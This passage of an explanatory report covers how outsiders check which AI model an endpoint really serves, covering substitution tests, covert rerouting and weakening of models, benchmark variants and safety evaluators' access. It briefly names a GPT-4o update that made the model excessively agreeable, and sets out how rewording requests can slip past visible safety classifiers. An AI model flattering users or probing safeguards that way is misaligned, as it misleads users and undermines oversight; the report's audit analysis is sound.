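A wrong name therefore doesn't prove that the host swapped the model. A host can also put any name in the system prompt, so a right name doesn't prove honesty. Cai and colleagues used the system prompt to tell three other models that they were Llama, and the models mostly repeated the claim. When the researchers asked models about their size or compression, fewer than 5% of the answers were correct.

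The answers can still help fingerprint a model. If the official Phi-3-mini regularly answers that it is GPT-4, an endpoint sold as Phi-3-mini should make the same mistake. Pasquini and colleagues found "Who created you?" to be the most consistent question of this kind.

### Models whose weights are secret

API-TAIL and the rank test need the claimed model's weights, so an outsider can't use either method on GPT-6 Astra or Claude. For these models, the auditor needs a trusted reference, normally the developer's own service.

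*KBF* describes a test of this kind that uses obscure facts. The auditor asks the official service for numbers its model is unlikely to have learned well, perhaps the height of a minor mountain, and keeps the questions that get a stable answer. A wrong answer is still useful if it is repeatable, because another model is unlikely to make the same mistake. In a trial with four models, the official services repeated their recorded answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave the same answers 44% to 79% of the time.

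The auditor then measures how often the official service disagrees with its own earlier answers, and flags an endpoint that disagrees significantly more often. In tests on 16 commercial models, the test caught all 155 substitutions by models in the same or a lower price tier. It gave no false alarms in 16 checks of honest endpoints, or in another 30 with different settings. If all 46 checks were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. In simulations, the test had a 95% chance of detecting a provider that used a different model for 15% of requests. On six real platforms, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

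Random numbers are another source of evidence, because models are bad at producing them and each is bad in its own way. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe IRIS, a test that repeatedly asks an endpoint for random digits and counts the answers that are unusual for the named model. It can also estimate how much traffic a provider diverts. If unusual answers make up a share *a* of the named model's output, a share *b* of the substitute's and a share *f* of the endpoint's, the diverted share is

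(*f* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

For example, if *a* is 2%, *b* is 50% and *f* is 16%, the provider is diverting about 14/48, or 29%, of its requests.

With 80 requests and 30% substitution, IRIS had an average power of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures leave out 54 of the 272 pairs of models, mostly close relatives, which were too similar for the test to separate well. The number of requests an auditor needs depends on how distinctive the substitute is. If some of its answers would almost never come from the named model, halving the substituted share roughly doubles the requests needed. In one comparison, the auditor needed about 8 requests at 40%, 16 at 20%, 32 at 10% and 64 at 5%. If the two models' answers overlap heavily, halving the share quadruples the requests needed.

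IRIS also told the two hosts apart in 14 of 15 pairs that were selling the same published model. The researchers attribute the differences to compression and to the software that runs the model. A test this sensitive is a problem for anyone who wants to accuse a host, because it may flag many hosts that never swapped the model.

### What a pass covers

A pass is stronger evidence when the test has more power. A provider that diverts 10% of its traffic to the previous Qwen release would pass the 200-request audit two times out of three, and three independent audits in a row 30% of the time. Repeating the audit makes it more likely to catch the diversion but also raises the risk of flagging an honest host. If each audit has a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, at least one of the three will flag an honest host about 10% of the time.

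A pass also covers only the period of the test. One reseller that matched the official service in Wu and colleagues' first test no longer matched it in the second. An auditor who wants to vouch for a service over a year has to keep testing it, preferably at irregular times. A provider may treat test requests differently from customers' requests, in which case a pass covers only the test requests.

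Cai and colleagues found that token probabilities are stronger evidence of which model is answering than text is, because even small changes to a model's weights measurably change the probabilities. But the provider has to release them. In March 2025, four of the 11 services they listed released no token probabilities, and none released them for more than the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Hardware attestation could give still stronger evidence, but it also requires the provider's cooperation.

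## Model makers that switch or weaken a model without telling the user

Outside tests of models with secret weights, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude, rely on the developer's own service as a trusted reference. But developers sometimes send a request to a different model from the one the user chose, or deliberately weaken the chosen model's answer, and they have not always told the user.

### Why developers route requests

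Model makers usually switch or weaken a model to cut costs and answer faster. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began to send easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasons before it answers. The router that chose between them failed for part of the first day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. He promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

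Developers also switch models for safety reasons. A classifier, a separate program that sorts requests by risk, checks the conversation, and if it finds signs of danger, the service switches to a less capable or more cautious model. This is gentler than a refusal because the people flagged, most of whom are probably harmless, still get an answer.

Switching models is not misrepresentation if the user has chosen a service that picks the model, as in ChatGPT's automatic mode. If the user chose or paid for a particular model, switching it secretly is misrepresentation, even when the developer has a good reason. Similarly, a pharmacist who replaces a drug for a sound medical reason must still name the new drug on the label.

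### Emotional conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers after many of them protested. Some of them were attached to GPT-4o's warm style and paid largely to keep it. In late September 2025, they noticed that some replies no longer sounded like GPT-4o. Users who inspected the data behind the replies found that a version of GPT-5 had written them.

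Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then said that OpenAI was testing a safety router. When a message touched on sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take more care. The switch applied to one message at a time. OpenAI had a serious reason to do this, since the parents of a teenager who died by suicide had sued it that August over his conversations with ChatGPT. In early September, it had also announced that it would soon route some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected.

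The public knew from that announcement that switches would happen, but users could not tell from it which replies were affected. Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, which was little help to people who never asked because they had no reason to suspect a switch. OpenAI later added an on-screen label showing when another model had answered. This solved the disclosure problem but did not satisfy adults who wanted GPT-4o for every message.

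### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), it was the first model the company rated "High" for cybersecurity risk and the first it directly trained to find software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, but it took precautions anyway. In the current version of the launch post, the company warns that it may automatically route suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, an older model. In *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI also warned that while it adjusted its monitors, they might affect legitimate developers.

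On February 12, a subscriber who had been using the new model since the morning noticed that it had become much slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging, found that GPT-5.2 was answering, and posted the log on the forum Hacker News (*Ask HN*, 2026). According to a follow-up comment, the rerouting returned even after the user had verified their identity with OpenAI.

A bug led OpenAI to flag some users who had done nothing suspicious, and the company fixed it. OpenAI also made the mistake of rerouting users before it had built a way to tell them. A user's post in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* repeats what appears to be a statement from OpenAI that it planned to add notifications to every version of Codex, its programming tool.

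How much these users lost depended on what they were doing, as OpenAI's own test scores show.

| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing real software) | 56.8% | 55.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (working by typed commands) | 77.3% | 62.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer by sight) | 64.7% | 37.9% |
| Cybersecurity challenges | 77.6% | 67.7% |

A user who checked the service with tasks like those in SWE-Bench Pro would almost certainly not have noticed the switch. Slowness was a poor clue too, because another user in the forum thread had found GPT-5.3-Codex itself about three times slower than its predecessor. The name in the log was much better evidence because it came directly from OpenAI, so no reseller could have altered it, and OpenAI had no motive to name a weaker model than the one it was running.

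According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), by April Codex displayed a notice when it rerouted a request and logged the change. The classifier still raised false alarms, including one for a user who was tidying up the interface of their own program, and repeated flags could send all of an account's requests to GPT-5.2. Vaughan advises businesses with compliance rules to account in their records for the possibility that a session may run on a different model from the one they configured.

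With GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead displays a message when a request needs an extra safety check, and lets the user wait or retry with a faster, less capable model. It promises that this control will not "silently switch models". The main drawback for users is now the wait. After an account makes many risky requests, OpenAI may apply the check to all of its requests, including those unrelated to security or biology.

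### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, but adds extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the two models' abilities and risks, describes most of these safeguards as classifiers that detect cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers.

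When a request triggers one of these classifiers in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. When a request comes through Fable's API, the service by default blocks it and returns a reason. Anthropic said in its launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, that more than 95% of sessions have no fallback.

Buyers could also see how the visible safeguards affected performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a later version of the test in the table, 20.9% of Fable's attempts fell back to Opus 4.8. Fable scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone.

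Anthropic handled one more topic differently. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, quotes the relevant passage from the first version of the card. It concerned requests about "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing AI chips. These safeguards would "not be visible to the user", and Fable would not fall back to another model. Anthropic would instead make Fable less effective, and it named three methods:

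- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction to stay general.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers that the service adds to the model's internal calculations as it runs, which push its behavior in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often new ones added to the model, and leaves nearly all the original weights alone.

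Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Since requests did not fall back to another model, customers presumably paid Fable's full price, twice that of Opus, for the weakened answers.

Some press accounts got the mechanism wrong. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes Fable as quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model, but no other model was involved. The difference matters to investigators because the Codex user found another model's name in a log, while a Fable user would have found only "Fable 5". A user who got a bad answer would hardly care whether fine-tuning, prompt modification or steering vectors had caused it, but the methods differ under Sun and colleagues' definition of a model as its weights and architecture. Fine-tuning would have produced a different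 model, prompt modification would have changed only the system around the model, and steering vectors don't fit clearly into either category.

Users could also have mistaken the weakened answers for ordinary errors. Anthropic explains in the revised card that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures. Users of any model are used to seeing some reasoning failures.

AI researchers and policy experts began to object within hours of the release, and Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. The company apologized, and a spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Requests about frontier model development now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like those about the other topics. Anthropic revised the system card on June 11 and listed the change at the front.

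### The argument over hidden safeguards

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the statement in which Anthropic apologized and gave its original reasons for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release the model sooner.

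Notifying users does make a classifier easier to probe. Suppose that one rewording in ten gets a forbidden request past the classifier. If a notice follows every failure, a rival laboratory needs about ten attempts and knows when it has succeeded. Without notices, it has ten plausible answers and has to work out which one to trust, perhaps by running expensive training experiments. A developer can compensate by making a visible classifier flag anything close to the forbidden topic, but the classifier then flags more harmless requests too. Anthropic warned that its own change might have this effect, according to Goldman.

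A review on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts this reasoning but still calls the hidden safeguard a serious mistake, because it makes even unaffected users suspicious. Secretly weakening 0.03% of requests may leave users worried about 3% of them. The review argues that visibly downgrading 0.3% of requests, ten times as many, would do less harm. The 3% is only an illustration, and the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. When every downgrade comes with a notice, users know that the other answers came from Fable at full strength. Without notices, they have reason to suspect that any poor answer about machine learning was weakened.

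False positives also do more damage when they are hidden. Suppose a graduate student asks Fable to code a new training method and compare it with the standard one. The classifier mistakes this for frontier development, and the weakened code makes the new method look useless. The student abandons a good idea and may publish the negative result, with nothing in the record to explain the error. With a visible fallback, the student would know that Opus 4.8 had written the code and could check it or use another tool. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" for this purpose. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field.

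The safeguard could also have harmed safety research. An outside evaluator who used Fable to measure how much AI can speed up AI development would probably have triggered it, and so underestimated the ability that worried Anthropic. Evaluators with access to Mythos 5, such as the research group METR, would not have had this problem, but most researchers did not have that access.

Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. His objection is to the restriction itself, so it applies equally to the visible version. According to the LessWrong review, it is legitimate for a company to keep its product from helping competitors build their own. The review also reports that Anthropic's main targets were foreign adversaries, who can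 easily get around terms of service and account bans.

The review also partly defends Anthropic, on the grounds that every AI company already limits its models in ways users can't see, mostly through training. But training changes the model that everyone uses, so its effects show up in tests and published scores. The hidden safeguard acted only on selected requests, so Fable could score highly on coding tests and still give a weakened answer to a customer with a similar problem in a field the safeguard targeted.

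Overall, the critics have the better argument. Hiding the safeguard would have slowed evasion, but probably least for the well-funded laboratories that worried Anthropic most. Those laboratories could read the system card, learn which topics to distrust, and pay for experiments to check Fable's suggestions. A small team that had not read the card was more likely to accept a weakened answer. Anthropic could also have enforced its terms in other ways, such as refusing requests openly and vetting customers before giving them access.

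### Does a 319-page document count as telling the user?

Anthropic disclosed the hidden safeguard in the card, which was public from the day of the release and named the topics, the methods and the expected share of traffic. A company that intended to deceive its customers would be unlikely to publish this. The public documentation served its purpose, since critics found the passage within hours and got the policy changed.

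However, few customers read a document of that length before using a product, and Anthropic's more prominent launch post could easily have misled them. The post said that requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation could fall back to Opus 4.8, and promised, "Users will be informed whenever this occurs." A reader would conclude that Anthropic always told users when Fable gave them a weaker response. The promise was true for the topics it covered, but Anthropic had decided not to tell them when this happened on another topic.

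Even a customer who had read all 319 pages would not have known which answers to doubt. The average of 0.03% is reassuring for most people, but it hides a large difference between customers. Suppose that the affected organizations sent 0.1% of all traffic and received all the weakened answers. Then

0.03% / 0.1% = 30%

of their requests would be affected. If they were larger than average and sent 1% of all traffic, the figure would be 3%. An organization that built language models could not tell from the card which figure was closer to its own, or whether a particular answer was one of the weakened ones.

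The card therefore counts as public disclosure, and it allowed researchers and regulators to object to the practice. But a user who asked for help with a training system would not learn from the card that the answer they received had been deliberately weakened. Anthropic could have told them in a notice with the answer, as it already did for its other safeguards.

### Why random tests would miss it

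Statistical tests can often detect a provider that diverts a tenth of its traffic. A safeguard that affects 0.03% of requests is far harder to find. If an auditor sends 200 requests that resemble ordinary traffic, the expected number of affected ones is

200 × 0.0003 = 0.06

and the chance of meeting at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0003)²⁰⁰ ≈ 5.8%

About 94 audits out of 100 would not contain a single weakened answer, so even a perfect test would find nothing in them. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditor would need about 10,000 requests, and would then have to recognize one poor answer among them. Average scores would barely change either. Even if every weakened answer were completely wrong, Fable's accuracy across all traffic would fall by at most 0.03 percentage points.

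These figures are optimistic, because audit questions usually don't resemble ordinary traffic. An auditor who asks for continuations of Wikipedia articles or for obscure facts will never ask about AI chip design, however many requests they send. The auditor also has no trustworthy answers to compare against, because the developer's own service is under suspicion.

An auditor who knew the topic could do much better by writing each of 100 programming problems twice, once as part of a system for training language models and once as part of a weather simulation. If Fable solved 80% of the weather versions and 60% of the others, a standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the difference almost nine times in ten. The auditor would also need to give both versions to an unrestricted model, in case the wording itself made one set harder. But outsiders knew which topic to test only because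 Anthropic had published it.

### When users think a model has become worse

Without a practical test, users can often rely only on their impressions. Goldman notes that developers complained earlier in 2026 that Anthropic had quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, in ways that reduced its performance. Many suspected that the company had secretly weakened the model or replaced it with a cheaper one.

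In April Anthropic reported that it had traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times. A bug had repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that resumed after a long break. A new instruction to keep answers brief had reduced the quality of the code the model wrote. Anthropic had not replaced the model, and it reversed or fixed all three changes.

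The users were right that the product had become worse, but they could not tell why from their impressions alone. Lowering the default was a deliberate choice that users could undo in their settings, while the lost reasoning was an accident. To users, both looked much like a secret switch to a weaker model. The Codex subscriber had a similar impression in February and was right that the model had been switched, but a log was needed to confirm it.

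Hidden safeguards make it harder to settle disputes about how many requests they affect. The LessWrong review mentions many confident claims on social media that Fable's safeguard must have affected far more than 0.03% of requests. Anthropic could check that figure against its records, but users could not.

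## When the version tested is not the version in use

A model's published test scores may not describe the product customers get, because the tested version can be different. This can happen even if the company never secretly switches or weakens an answer. During training, a developer saves many checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at different stages, and it can have any of them tested. It can also tune a special variant for a particular test, or let the tested model use more computing power per answer than customers will get. Safety evaluators often test a model with its safeguards switched off, and the developer may change the product after testing.

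In all these cases, the score is accurate for the version tested. A special variant usually makes the product look better than it is, while an early checkpoint can make the model in use look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it is.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released the weights of its model Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, and advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena. Visitors to the site type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time. Maverick's score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

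The score belonged to "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a variant that Meta had tuned for conversation. The announcement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", but that was easy to overlook. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison first took the score for the released model's and then added a correction. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the variant's contests, and The Decoder noted that its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released model ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

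The leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customized models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized. This criticism was fair, because Meta gave the score in a sentence praising Maverick's ratio of performance to cost. Readers would naturally assume they could get that performance by downloading Maverick.

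LMArena, now called Arena, promised to update its policies. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out its current rules. A company that wants a score listed before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. These rules would have covered Maverick, but they include no method for discovering a difference. The company may also choose the system prompt for its entry, so customers could get different answers from the same weights.

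### Choosing the best of many variants

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies had been testing many unreleased variants on the leaderboard under made-up names. They analyzed 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 companies, and collected another 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 to look for private variants. They counted 27 from Meta in March, just before Llama 4 was released, ten from Google over the three months, and none from academic laboratories. They seem to have identified the makers partly by asking the models who made them, which is often unreliable, but LMArena did not dispute the count. The paper discloses that many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

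A model's score depends on both its ability and the luck of which prompts and voters it gets. If a company tests several variants and publishes only the best score, that score will tend to overstate the model's ability. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The margin of error on each score was about 20 points, so chance explains the gap. With errors that large, the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

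The paper's simulations suggested larger gains, but its figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points for ten variants, and another gives about 50 points for 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible, because a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical copies would score about 14 points too high.

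LMArena also argued, correctly, that new votes after a model's release soon remove the effect of luck. Under its current rules, it marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. But new votes don't remove real differences between variants, which can be larger than the effect of luck. Two versions of another Cohere model, both candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059. LMArena thinks it is good for companies to use its site to find the version people prefer. The researchers worry that companies will instead find the version that suits the site's voters but is no better at anything else.

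They tested this by training a model on different mixtures of data. When the share of data from the leaderboard rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a model, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

Both sides have a point about the charge of favoritism. LMArena had published a policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, and said that any company could test as many as its capacity allowed. But it also said that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that companies may test multiple variants, so smaller laboratories may well not have known that they could.

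Testing 27 variants and releasing the best one slightly inflates the score, but it is not misrepresentation. Maverick's case was worse because Meta advertised the score of a variant it did not release.

### o3 before and after release

In December 2024, OpenAI invited the non-profit ARC Prize to test a model called o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it again on the same semi-private puzzles.

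| Version | Computing setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, December 2024 | Low | 75.7% |
| o3-preview, December 2024 | High (172 times as much) | 87.5% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Low | 41% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium | 53% |

The preview's "low" setting differed from the released model's. Even at that setting, running the preview on 400 public puzzles cost $6,677, or about $17 each (Willison, 2024). If cost rises in proportion to computing, the high setting cost about $2,900 per puzzle, and later estimates were roughly ten times higher. The released o3 cost $1.22 to $2.52 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the test. This comparison is rough because the puzzles differ.

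In the high setting, the preview made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. Suppose a model finds the right answer in 40% of its attempts, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. If it makes 1,000 attempts and gives the most common answer, it is almost always right. A customer who pays for one attempt gets the same weights but a product that is right only 40% of the time.

The preview and released versions of o3 differed in more than computing. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model that could handle images and was tuned for chat. OpenAI had also trained the preview on three quarters of the test's public training puzzles, but had not directly trained the released model on them. Because all of this changed at once, outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed to the lower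 score.

ARC Prize handled the mismatch well. On the day of the release, it added a notice to its original post, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, and it published the new results six days later. At its high setting, the released model returned only 37 of 100 answers, and 82% of those were right. The easier puzzles tended to finish first, so 82% exaggerates the model's ability and makes it seem close to the preview. Counting the missing answers as wrong gives about 30%. ARC Prize kept the 82% figure off its leaderboard and published it only with a warning. But it could explain the mismatch only because OpenAI confirmed it, and anyone who had seen only the December headlines would still have expected about 76% from a product called o3.

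### Staged demonstrations

A demonstration can also show a version of a product that nobody can use. On December 6, 2023, Google introduced its Gemini model with a video in which Gemini seemed to watch and comment live as someone drew, gestured and did a sleight-of-hand trick. Google told Bloomberg that it had given the model still images and typed prompts. In the video, Gemini recognizes a game of rock, paper, scissors from hand movements. According to Google's blog post about the demonstration, the model had received pictures of all three hand shapes together, with a hint that it was a game.

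According to the law firm Kelley Drye, Google's video began with the disclaimer "Sequences shortened throughout", and a note below the "more" button said that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the model's answers. Viewers would conclude that they were watching a real conversation edited for speed. They had to follow a link to the blog post to learn that there had been no conversation.

The National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the American advertising industry's self-regulatory program, opened an inquiry into a Google video demonstrating Gemini. Google agreed to unlist the video, which removed it from search results, but people can still watch it alongside the blog post. NAD did not decide whether the video was misleading, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024).

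In April 2025, the National Advertising Division (NAD) recommended that Apple change or drop the words "Available Now" in advertising for its AI features, some of which Apple had not yet released. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) lists such premature claims among the problems NAD keeps finding in AI advertising, along with demonstrations that imply performance the product can't consistently deliver. NAD's decisions aren't legally binding, and few of them have examined the technology itself. According to the law firm Katten, only one decision in 2025 directly assessed the technical evidence for an "AI-powered" claim.

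A buyer can guard against staging by choosing the inputs and using an account the seller doesn't know about. The unknown account matters because a seller can also stage a trial, as Nate allegedly did when its workers prioritized investors' orders.

### What safety evaluators receive

Outside safety evaluators often need a version of a model that customers can't get. When the research group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), and access to the model's raw reasoning. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes that cybersecurity evaluations normally run without the safeguards in the released model. These tests show what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, but not how hard it is to get past them. Evaluators therefore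 need to test both versions and report which one produced each score.

METR accessed the models through OpenAI's API, so it presumably had to trust OpenAI about which checkpoint it was testing. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the report. METR (2026) writes that the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that depended on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

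The version can also change between the test and the release. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then received a newer checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and a second simulation that no model had solved before in three of ten.

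The first improvement could be luck, since two equally good checkpoints would show an improvement at least that large nearly a fifth of the time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides stronger evidence from about 15 cybersecurity tests, finding that the early version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the later one was much better at exploiting software flaws and about seven months ahead of the trend. Anthropic's partner companies had received the later version on April 7. Some people who argued that Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5 were therefore right about the version in the published tests but wrong about the one in use.

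An evaluator may also get no access to a model before its release. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic did not give AISI a later restricted model, Mythos 5.1, before releasing it to partners on September 1, 2026. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that Anthropic had previously given government testers models from several stages of development and changed its safeguards in response to their findings.

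### Matching the test to the product

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documents and APIs of nine developers to see whether outsiders can connect a published safety evaluation to the model a company currently serves. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the system answering requests was the one evaluated. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request a dated version such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the report doesn't state which dated version produced the results.

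Only Anthropic named a fixed version that customers could also request, but some of its figures for dangerous abilities were the highest from several internal versions. The companies may keep exact records internally, but regulators and customers who have only the public documents can't use them. One researcher did all the scoring, though a colleague checked the evidence.

Even if the version tested matches the version in use, the match may not last. Abraham and Bucknall use "silent update" for a change that materially affects a system's behavior without public disclosure. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months. These updates were not silent, because DeepSeek listed them in its release notes, but a program that used the name would have received different models. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and the company reversed it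 within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o days earlier could not tell whether their results still applied.

OpenAI returns a code with each answer that is meant to identify the configuration behind it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of this code for six model names over two months. The code was not stable enough to identify a system for any of the six, even for dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed. A new code may reflect a change in hardware or software rather than in weights, so this doesn't prove that the models' behavior changed. But an evaluator can't rely on the code to confirm that the version tested is the version in use.

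Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product whose test results did not describe its ordinary use. In 2015, American regulators announced that software in the cars detected laboratory tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. As with Maverick, the test results were real but did not apply to what customers got. However, Volkswagen hid its software from regulators, while Meta labelled its variant experimental and OpenAI confirmed that o3 had changed. Volkswagen also sold the same car that it sent for testing, so researchers at West Virginia University could expose the problem by measuring exhaust from ordinary cars on the road. Their results stayed valid because the cars did not change overnight, whereas an AI service can. A closer parallel to Volkswagen is a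 reseller that sends test-like requests to the genuine model and other requests to a cheaper one.

AI evaluators could adapt that road test by keeping their prompts and the answers from before the release, then sending the same prompts to the public service from an ordinary customer account. Early access would give them the trusted reference that outsiders normally lack for models with secret weights. They would need many prompts, because two checkpoints of one model are hard to tell apart, and the prompts would have to be harmless so that safeguards did not affect the answers. The evaluators might also need the developer's permission. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit it, although Cohere had the second-highest disclosure score of the nine.

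## Evidence from inside the company

Outsiders have to infer what produces a service's answers from the answers themselves, but the company usually has records that show it. Inspectors have rarely used such records to expose a false claim. The table shows how the main cases were discovered.

| Case | Who noticed | Evidence | Time since the first claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate | A reporter | Accounts from people who knew the company's practices | About three years |
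| Presto | SEC staff | Not disclosed | About 23 months |
| Composer 2 | A developer | A model name in network traffic | Hours |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | A subscriber | A model name in a log | Seven days |
| Claude Fable 5 | Readers of the system card | A paragraph in a 319-page document | Hours |

According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), Saniger was misleading Nate's investors by spring 2019, and the news article that exposed the company appeared in June 2022. Presto did not begin correcting its claims until October 2023. The SEC did not explain what prompted its investigation.

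No scheduled audit found any of the five cases. In the two slow cases, which involved hidden workers, the evidence was mostly inside the company. In the three quick cases, customers could find the evidence themselves, though at Cursor this was apparently an accident. The developer who found Kimi's name in Composer 2's traffic called the gap "probably an oversight", VentureBeat reported.

Five well-known cases are not a fair sample, because an audit that corrects a claim before launch attracts no attention and nobody can count the false claims that remain hidden. Audits can find problems when they are carried out, as the New York State Comptroller's audit of the city's hiring law did. Presto, by contrast, had no established process for checking its regulatory filings, and the SEC found that nobody there was formally responsible for their accuracy.

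Financial audits don't fill this gap if the auditors rely on what managers give them. Quinn Emanuel describes Kubient, an advertising company that said its AI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data. According to the SEC, it had analyzed no actual data. The SEC accused the former chief executive of lying to auditors as well as investors. In a parallel criminal case, he pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. The product's processing logs would have been better evidence than what the chief executive told the auditors.

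### Records that test a claim of automation

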